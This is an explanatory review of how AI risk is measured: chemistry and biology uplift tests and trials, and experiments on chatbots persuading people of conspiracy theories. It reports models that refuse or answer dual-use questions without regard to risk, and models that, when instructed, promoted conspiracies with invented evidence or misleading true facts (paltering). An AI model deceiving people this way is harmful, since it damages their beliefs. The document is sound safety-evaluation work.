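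Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that many safety tests use openly harmful requests, which are unlike most questions people ask about chemistry. DualChem uses ambiguous questions that could come from a graduate student whose experiment has failed or from someone who intends harm. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The subjects range from designing molecules to purifying and validating them. Scale keeps the questions private because, as its policy head told FedScoop, models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, meaning they learn the test more than the subject.

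Scale tested more than 30 models. Their average accuracy was about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model's help and about 48% with it.

The participants were a sensible choice because they resemble the people with basic technical backgrounds described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds. But the size of the gain is hard to interpret without knowing what resources the unaided participants had. Sehwag does not say in the announcement whether they could search the web, how many people took part or which model the aided participants used. FedScoop explains uplift as the help a model gives beyond the user's existing knowledge, which suggests, but does not establish, that the unaided participants worked from memory.

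DualChem's 16-point gain probably overstates how much the model adds, unless the unaided participants had the internet. Suppose they didn't, and that a search engine alone would have raised their score from 32% to 42%. The model would then account for only 6 of the 16 points. Anthropic has argued that testers should measure a model's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which is the internet. Scale's own researchers did this in a study of biology tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet.

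DualChem also tests propensity. Sehwag reports that models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantial answer. Whether a model noticed a risk was only weakly related to whether it refused. When Scale asked models to rate the seriousness of the risk in a scenario, their ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to answer more often when the benefit was high and the risk low, and to refuse more often in the opposite case, but "we actually don't see this dependency".

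Scale chose questions with legitimate uses, so a high rate of answering is not a failure in itself, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists. It is more worrying that the models did not answer or refuse according to the balance of risk and benefit. Refusals that have little to do with that balance inconvenience honest users and do little to prevent misuse. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may not be enough for ambiguous questions. That seems right, since a model would need evidence beyond the text of such a question to tell who is asking and why.

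### Why scores overstate practical ability

Practical work requires many correct answers in a row. Suppose a novice relies on the model at ten points in a procedure, and the model is right 78% of the time, roughly GLM-5.3's score on WMDP-Chem. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8%. An experienced chemist would notice and fix some of the mistakes, but a novice is much less able to.

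Some newer tests are designed to measure directly how well a model solves problems with several steps. *ChemInsight* (2026) groups 203 questions into 50 bundles of linked questions that get progressively harder, like a real research problem. Besides the proportion of correct answers, it reports a "depth score" for how far a model gets through a problem. WMDP-Chem's single percentage for unconnected questions does not show where in a longer task a model fails.

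A model can also be strong in one part of chemistry and weak in another that matters more in practice. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* (November 2026) introduced MedChemBench, a test of the reasoning that chemists use to develop medicines, with 99 problems drawn from 117 papers and patents. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available marks overall and 95.4% for assembling molecular structures correctly. It earned only about half the marks for choosing between compounds and for predicting the numerical values of their properties.

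In one problem, the model had to make predictions about three related compounds that might block a protein involved in cancer. The problem left out the results of later experiments, in which one compound worked inside cells at a lower concentration, while another crossed cell barriers more easily and lasted longer against liver enzymes. A chemist has to weigh such differences before deciding what to make next, and the model did worst at this. OpenAI cautioned that the results do not establish whether a model can discover a drug or improve decisions in a laboratory. It also could not rule out that models had already seen some of the published material.

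The wording of a question can also affect the score. *ChemDIRT* (2026) tested models on chemistry tasks using several equivalent versions of the instructions and found that performance could change sharply between versions. Many models did well only on a narrow range of tasks or with one way of representing molecules. Someone who needs help in a laboratory may not phrase a problem in the way that suits the model, or know which details to include.

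This may partly explain why the chemistry graduates in Scale's study scored only about 48% with a model's help, while the average model scored about 50% alone and the best about 67%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology: models working alone often outscored the people who used them. A model's own score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a novice will do with it.

Knowing what to do is also different from being able to do it. Activesite, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares the gap between test scores and laboratory ability to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving. AISI says knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match a PhD researcher's laboratory support. Li and colleagues point out that some chemical work is much harder outside a well-equipped, regulated laboratory.

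Models may be getting better at turning knowledge into useful advice. AISI tests how well they help people fix failed laboratory experiments, and found that the best models were up to 90% better at this than human experts. A person still has to carry out the advice, but it is much closer to practical help than a multiple-choice answer is.

### What a saturated test can still show

The top three models in Reflection's comparison were 1.2 points apart on WMDP-Chem, so the test can no longer rank them. A test can stop separating the best models even when their scores are well below 100%, as they are here, for instance if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

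Expert baselines can lose their value in a similar way. On a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the expert baseline of 31%. When every model beats the experts, readers learn little from a developer's announcement that a new model has done so too.

This matters particularly for WMDP-Chem because its low scores were meant to be the informative ones. None of the models that Reflection compared scored low, and even the weakest got 58.6%, or about 45% after correction for guessing. The test can therefore no longer rule out much for models of this class, and Li and colleagues never meant a high score to prove that a model was dangerous.

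A knowledge test can still help to check whether a safeguard has worked. If a developer filters hazardous material out of the training data, or removes the knowledge after training, the score should fall towards 25%. A model that still scores 70% has not lost the knowledge. A fall is less conclusive, because the model may retain knowledge that the questions do not bring out. Li and colleagues checked for this in biology and hacking by training a simple program to read the answers from the model's internal activity. The program did only slightly better than chance.

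Researchers can also use an old test to track how an ability spreads. If a small model that runs on an ordinary laptop reaches a score that only the largest models once reached, many more people have access to the knowledge being tested.

Finally, an unexpected score can show testers where to look more closely. Beam came first of the 13 models on the pathogen test but scored nearer the bottom of the range than the top on WMDP-Chem. It may be weaker in chemistry than in biology. It may also have done worse on WMDP-Chem because it had to pick a letter at once, whereas it could reason at length in the pathogen test. Reflection could find out by rerunning the 408 questions and letting Beam reason before each answer.

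## Does a model help people do more than a web search would?

A model's score on exam questions measures only what the model can do alone, however long it reasons. To find out what people can do with its help, researchers run human uplift studies. DualChem ran a simple one that compared chemistry graduates with and without a model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a fuller description, because some people use "uplift" for dangerous gains in ability and others for any improvement in performance. The description should name the AI system, the outcome, the population and what the comparison group used instead. Changing any of these can change the result, so readers need to know all four to interpret a claim such as "the model gave no uplift".

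### How an uplift study works

Most studies recruit novices, because many developers' thresholds concern non-experts. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, describes an emerging consensus on a threshold of "non-expert uplift" in biology. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

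Researchers then assign participants to groups at random. If people could choose, those who were already good with chatbots might pick the model, and their skill would look like the model's help. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

The comparison group usually gets web search, so that the study does not credit the model with everything that participants could have looked up.

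Experts grade written answers without knowing which group they came from, so that their opinions of AI do not affect the scores. They may still sometimes guess the group from the style of an answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that people with a model wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists.

Researchers decide what result will count as uplift before they see the data. A study with many measures will usually show an impressive difference on at least one of them by chance, so a company that chose its measure afterwards could pick one that supported the answer it preferred.

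### Amazon's study

Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons requires "material uplift", which testers have to define in measurable terms. Amazon's researchers did this in July 2026 with the firm Nemesys Insights, and tested a model that Amazon had not yet released (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*).

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 participants across the four CBRN domains. Chemistry participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not hold a degree in it. The researchers reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice, and that people with much more training could manage without it. The nuclear part had no minimum because an introductory course would be of little use there.

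Participants played the part of a malicious actor and wrote plans, which nobody carried out. About a third wrote a plan in a six-hour session with a search engine, and another third wrote one with the model. The remaining third wrote a plan with the search engine and later revised it with the model in a four-hour session.

Gupta and colleagues used this design to measure two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is help in starting a plan. They measured it by comparing the plans people wrote using the model from the outset to all the first drafts people wrote using only search. "Revisionist" uplift is help in improving an existing plan. They measured it by comparing each reviser's second version to the first.

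A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Staff had removed remarks that would have revealed this. At least two technical experts judged the science of each plan, and at least two operational experts judged the rest of it. If two graders disagreed widely, another expert also scored the plan.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the researchers call the study a randomised trial in an appendix, but their description of the method includes no random draw. They say only that they tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Second, no group revised its plans with only a search engine, so any improvement on the second day could come partly from four more hours of work.

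### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues count a model as providing material uplift in a domain if the gain on at least one score is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the scale. The same score must meet both conditions for starting a plan and again for revising one.

Making many comparisons requires a correction because a significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which Amazon used, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each is tested at the 0.25% level, and the overall chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%.

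The experts scored accuracy and completeness from 0 to 10, so 10% of the scale is one point. If the plans that people wrote with only a search engine averaged 4.0 for accuracy, plans that people started with the model would have to average at least 5.0. Revised plans would have to score at least one point more, on average, than their first drafts. A gain of 0.9 points would be too small to count, however certain it was, and a gain of 1.5 points would not count if luck could easily explain it.

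Other scores are probabilities, such as the chance that a plan would succeed. For these, 10% of the scale means ten percentage points. A rise from 1% to 9% would fall short of that threshold, although it would make success nine times as likely. A fixed threshold in points suits ratings of quality, but it is a poor way to judge small probabilities of very serious harm.

### Results by domain

The rule confirmed material uplift in only one of the four domains.

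| Domain | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level or better |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No; an operational gain in revised plans, but no technical gain | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

Gupta and colleagues emphasise the technical gains in radiological plans that people started with the model. The model improved the non-scientific parts of existing chemical plans by an amount close to the threshold, but it did not improve the science.

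The last column shows how often experts judged the instruction in model-assisted plans to be at least as good as a PhD-level teacher's. The model exceeded the 10% threshold Amazon had set for this measure in every domain. This is consistent with the chemical result because the measure covers only plans that people wrote or revised with the model. If a search engine had led people to equally good instructions, the model could have scored 100% and added nothing. In the chemical domain, the two results together suggest that the model gave good technical explanations, but that participants wrote technically similar plans without it.

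Gupta and colleagues also compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of real attempts. Radiological plans passed this check on both measures, and chemical plans passed on one. The threshold for passing varied widely because it depended on how often past attempts in each domain had succeeded. On one measure, radiological plans passed with an average of 23% against a threshold of 7%, while chemical plans failed with an average of 11%, which was above the radiological threshold but below the chemical threshold of 55%.

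Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified and updating the system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. According to Gupta and colleagues, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when it was retested under the same framework. They describe the retest in one sentence, without scores or the number of participants, so outsiders cannot tell how far the uplift fell. The retest also does not show whether the model lost the ability or only stopped giving that help to ordinary users.

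### Is the rule too lenient?

The rule would clear a model that helps people who use it from the start but doesn't help them revise a plan written without it. Such a model could still help a malicious person, who needs only one of the two kinds of help. This could happen in practice, because Gupta and colleagues found that the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions in at least one domain.

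Requiring both tests to show an effect also makes a real effect easier to miss. If a model helps with both starting and revising, and each independent test has an 80% chance of detecting that help, the chance that both detect it is only 64%.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes a real gain harder to detect. Suppose that starting a plan with a model raises the plan's score by one point on average, and that scores have a standard deviation of two points. With groups the size of Amazon's in chemistry (45 plans with the model and 92 without), an ordinary significance test would detect the gain about 78% of the time. After a correction for 20 comparisons, the test would detect it only about 39% of the time.

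Researchers had already argued about this correction in 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts gained 0.88 points and the students 0.25. These gains were not statistically significant after the correction, but Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they would have been without it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction suits studies that test many unrelated hypotheses, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate.

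Marcus's objection applies less well to Amazon's study, because a gain on any one of its many scores could count. Without a correction, some score would probably have passed the significance test by chance. Amazon could have avoided much of the problem by naming one or two main scores in advance and correcting only for those.

Relying on the revision measure alone is also risky, because people who revised their plans had an extra session, which might have raised their scores even without the model. Requiring a gain in starting a plan as well guards against mistaking the effect of extra work for uplift. The comparison for starting a plan doesn't have this flaw, so a clear gain there should have been enough by itself. On this reading, the chemical result is still unconfirmed, because the gain appeared only in revision.

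The rule is therefore too lenient to be the only basis for deciding whether a model needs more protection, though Amazon did not use it quite that way. Gupta and colleagues recommend further work on the chemical gain, and say a developer should add protections and retest if a model exceeds even one of the supporting thresholds. This advice is much stricter than the rule, since the model exceeded the threshold for expert-level instruction in all four domains.

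### Biology, from written plans to computer tasks

Researchers have run more uplift studies in biology than in chemistry. The research institute RAND published an early one in January 2024, in which 15 teams of three people planned how to misuse biology. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. On a nine-point scale, teams with the first chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the graders thought no plan was likely to succeed.

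With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect. Some participants also struggled to get past the chatbots' refusals, so the study partly measured safeguards. During the study, RAND added a team that was very experienced with language models, and that team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than access to a model. Walsh thought RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only planning.

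Later models helped people more in small trials. According to Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Anthropic tested two models in 2025 with 8 to 10 people in each group. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

Zhang and colleagues used a wider range of tasks. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems from eight sets. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those without models had to use a version of Google Search that leaves out AI answers.

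Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large gain of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Those odds are about 1 to 19 at 5% accuracy and about 1 to 5 at 17%.

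Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. On a test about human pathogens they scored 41%, compared with 10% for novices without models and 31% for experts who had the internet. They also beat the experts on two of the other three sets with an expert baseline. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison with them is less even than the one between novices.

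In the eighth set, a long problem in virology, the novices without models scored 58% and those with models 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, which they suspect removed much of the models' advantage. If so, models help partly by finding and selecting the right material. The evidence is weak, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

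### A trial in a real laboratory

The research group Active Site ran an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether such gains carry over to practical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers' filters for dangerous content were off, so participants faced fewer safeguards than the public would.

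Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

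Some results suggested a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate disadvantage to a substantial gain.

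The result surprised many specialists. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, in a survey before the results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted on average that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Respondents also thought that a larger, fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected risk to rise more slowly than laboratory success, which makes sense if other obstacles remain.

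### Why a gain on paper can disappear at the bench

Part of the explanation is statistical, since a trial can miss a real difference. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Low numbers don't fully explain the difference, though. The upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task was 2.62, below the roughly 3.5-fold increase in Zhang and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and people, but it suggests that the models really did help less in the laboratory.

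Test questions also include the relevant details, whereas a beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem and work out what to tell the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack the knowledge to spot bad answers or ask good follow-up questions.

Text may also be a poor way to teach some of this work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

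In the cell-growing task, neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff include a co-author of the trial, argues that such trials may underestimate what models can contribute, because the results depend on the participants' skill in using a model as well as on the model's ability. For example, forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to identify a fault. People with more time and practice might do better.

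The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the tasks. Before the practical work, participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded at the task, which seemed to show that most failed at the hands-on stage.

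According to the notebooks, many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 had selected the right materials for their last attempt, and only 29 of those had also chosen a suitable method. If the 12 successes came from these 29 people, the success rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied.

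Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to bad advice, and found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Their 41% estimate may be too high for novices in general, since people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But a better model can fix mistakes made at the computer much more easily than poor laboratory technique. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

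METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the conclusions drawn from quicker tests. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Developers released four leading models during the trial.

### How much protection does hands-on skill give?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Someone could learn from a chatbot exactly how a card trick works and still drop the card. Some argue that tacit knowledge protects the public, because laboratory work requires a lot of it and a model can't move anyone's hands or give them years of experience. The very low completion rates in Active Site's trial support this argument, particularly because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working in secret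 would have to obtain.

Brent and McKelvey reply to this argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025. They contend that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They point to a past attacker who carried out complex technical work, and argue that a model can describe in words much of what makes such projects succeed. They also talked with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on difficult laboratory work.

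These conversations are evidence that models can explain more than some people had assumed, but Brent and McKelvey did not test whether a novice could follow the explanations. Active Site tested this with newer models and found no significant gain in the core tasks. But the reanalysis of the notebooks showed that this result does not establish that a lack of hands-on skill held people back.

It may be more useful to ask which skills are hard to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) rank skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They think that treating all these skills as one barrier makes it seem stronger than it is.

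Active Site's trial gives some support to this ranking. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. Far fewer people completed the whole sequence. Basic technique was therefore a weaker barrier than expected, while combining several kinds of work was a stronger one. The hardest skills on the list, such as finding the cause of an unfamiliar failure, depend partly on judgement, and a model that troubleshoots well might supply some of it.

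There is much less evidence on either side for chemistry. Of the 11 uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues compare, three took place in a laboratory. All three were in biology, and two had ten participants or fewer. Amazon's finding of no technical gain in chemistry comes from written plans, so it does not show how much a model would help a novice at a chemistry bench, where the practical skills and likely mistakes are different.

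## Can a model make people believe falsehoods?

A false claim can do harm without a laboratory, but only if someone reads and believes it, and it spreads only if people pass it on. Researchers test these steps separately because a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

### What a test of convincing misinformation can measure

Suppose a theatre's chatbot tells visitors that the ghost in the theatre's best trick is real. A researcher could show visitors the message and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. The answers matter to anyone who runs fake accounts, but a visitor who thinks a person wrote the message may still not believe it. The researcher could instead ask whether the message is true. This comes closer to measuring whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs, although visitors who say yes may have believed in ghosts already.

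Researchers can run an experiment to test whether a model's message changes people's beliefs, then question the participants again a month later to see whether any change lasted. They can also ask participants whether they would repeat the claim to friends, since people do not pass on everything they believe.

Early studies used single texts by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people a series of tweets and asked whether each was accurate and whether a Twitter user or GPT-3 had written it. They found that GPT-3's accurate tweets were easier to understand than those by people, and its false ones were more compelling. Participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written. The study did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

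In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues (2024) found that articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. When people edited the instructions to GPT-3 and picked out its better articles, those articles were on average at least as persuasive as the real propaganda. The finding has more to do with the cost of propaganda than with its power, because a propagandist could already get the same effect by paying writers.

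Later studies mostly use conversations, in which a model can answer a person's doubts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that talking with GPT-4o changed people's political opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Tests of single articles may therefore greatly understate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

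### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A model can also correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect remained two months later. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also increase belief in conspiracy theories.

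The researchers ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants could send up to ten messages, and conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. Participants then rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a rise in confidence usually meant that someone had moved further from the truth.

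In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that had nearly all of its safeguards removed. Belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two effects, so there was no sign that the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

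The averages don't show how much individual people shifted. When the model argued against a theory, 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Misleading arguments made many people somewhat more open to a theory, while accurate arguments led a smaller number to give one up almost entirely.

The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and 814 people. The results were much the same, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to, the same rate as the version without safeguards, so OpenAI's training had not taught it to refuse such instructions.

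### An instruction to tell the truth

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not promote the theory, and often argued against it after starting to set out accurate facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the others, the model did argue for the theory but raised belief by only roughly 7.6 points, about 64% of its earlier effect. The weighted average is 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4, or about 4.3 points, close to the measured rise. On these figures, each of these two changes accounts for about half of the reduction.

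The evidence for this safeguard is a little weaker than for the main effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described its first three experiments as preregistered, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plans beforehand. In the latest version, they say they did not register the third separately and call its results exploratory. They also recruited its participants separately, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment. Age probably doesn't explain the result, though, because it had no reliable link with how easily people changed their minds, and the model was about as good at arguing against theories as it was in the second experiment.

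The remaining rise of 4.6 points is perhaps the most troubling result of the three experiments, because it shows that a model can mislead people mainly with true statements. A chatbot trying to convince visitors that the theatre's ghost is real could mention that the staff sign an agreement never to discuss what happens backstage, that a stagehand resigned after the first performance, and that no visitor has ever photographed a wire. All of this might be true. The chatbot would only have to leave out that every magic theatre has such agreements and that the stagehand had found a better job.

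Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Under the truth instruction, only 5.9% of GPT-4o's claims supporting a theory were clearly false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by more than 10 points. A fact-checker checking each claim separately would find little to correct in such a conversation, so a filter for false statements would offer only partial protection.

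### Newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. Their developers' default safeguards were in place, but the researchers' instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results from all four experiments when the researchers told a model to argue for a theory.

| Model | Average change in belief | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Supporting claims that were false |
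|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They also lowered it at least as well, by 17 to 25 points. One likely reason is that they are better models, but the conversations were also longer, with these models writing about 2,580 words in each, twice as much as the ordinary GPT-4o.

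When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. These figures reflect the model's propensity and safeguards, so it may still be able to mislead people. But they show that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions without being told to stick to the truth.

The table also suggests that making more false claims does not make a model more convincing. Claude had the largest effect and made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini. This is only weak evidence, because there are just three models to compare.

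Costello and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade in either direction. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Education helped a little. Age, political views, religiosity and race made no reliable difference.

### Do corrections work?

The researchers could not ethically leave people with false beliefs, so everyone a model had tried to convince of a theory read a notice that the model might have used false information. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, these corrections lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. The second and fourth experiments had similar results. In the fourth, people a model had talked out of a theory also had a corrective conversation,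 which did not undo the change.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript and the instructions that produced it, and the participants had just learned they had probably been misled. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home may never see a correction, or see only a general one months later.

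The corrections also prevented Costello and colleagues from measuring how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The best available guide is research on other beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of their participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect on their political opinions remained. If false beliefs fade at a similar rate, a rise of 12 points would shrink to about four to five points.

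### Believing a claim and sharing it

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five language models scored each post on whether it supported or opposed the theory. Costello and colleagues then counted the people who were more likely than not to share a post on either side.

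Arguments against a theory cut the share of participants who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Arguments for a theory were much less effective. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

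The size of this difference depends on whether GPT-5.2 is included. Costello and colleagues report that, across all conversations, arguing against a theory affected sharing 28 times as much as arguing for one, but only about three times as much in conversations where the model followed its instructions. The larger ratio is a poor measure of persuasion. GPT-5.2's fall cancels out the other models' rises, so the four changes listed above average almost exactly zero, and dividing by a number that small gives a very large ratio.

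The increases in sharing with Claude and Grok also came close to statistical significance, and each was measured in only about 160 people, so a larger study might well confirm them. It is therefore safer to conclude that the models had a weak effect on sharing than that they had none.

One explanation is that people are more careful in public than in private. Sharing a false story can damage a person's reputation, and someone whose private rating has risen from 50 to 70 may still not want to defend the theory to friends. People whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for showed the same asymmetry, which fits this explanation. But the posts were imaginary, and people may behave differently on a real account, particularly an anonymous one.

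### A conflict over how people rated the models

Costello and colleagues report that participants thought better of the model that misled them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model that argued for a theory higher on the strength of its arguments, the amount of new information it gave and its collaborative tone. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose more.

The last paragraph of the results contradicts it. When the researchers combined the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, across all four experiments, the ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for the model that argued *against* the theory, and trust was slightly higher too. The paper does not explain the conflict.

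Both could be true only if the later experiments went strongly the other way. The first two experiments supplied about half of these conversations, and their ratings favoured the misleading model by about 0.25 standard deviations on average. For the combined result to be 0.23 in the other direction, the last two would have needed a gap of about 0.7 in that direction, since (0.7 − 0.25)/2 is roughly 0.23. A reversal that large would be a major finding, and the paper never mentions one. The paper may have reported the direction of the combined result the wrong way round. Until this is cleared up, the results of the first two experiments are more reliable. They suggest, at least, that people did not catch the model misleading them and rate it lower as a result.

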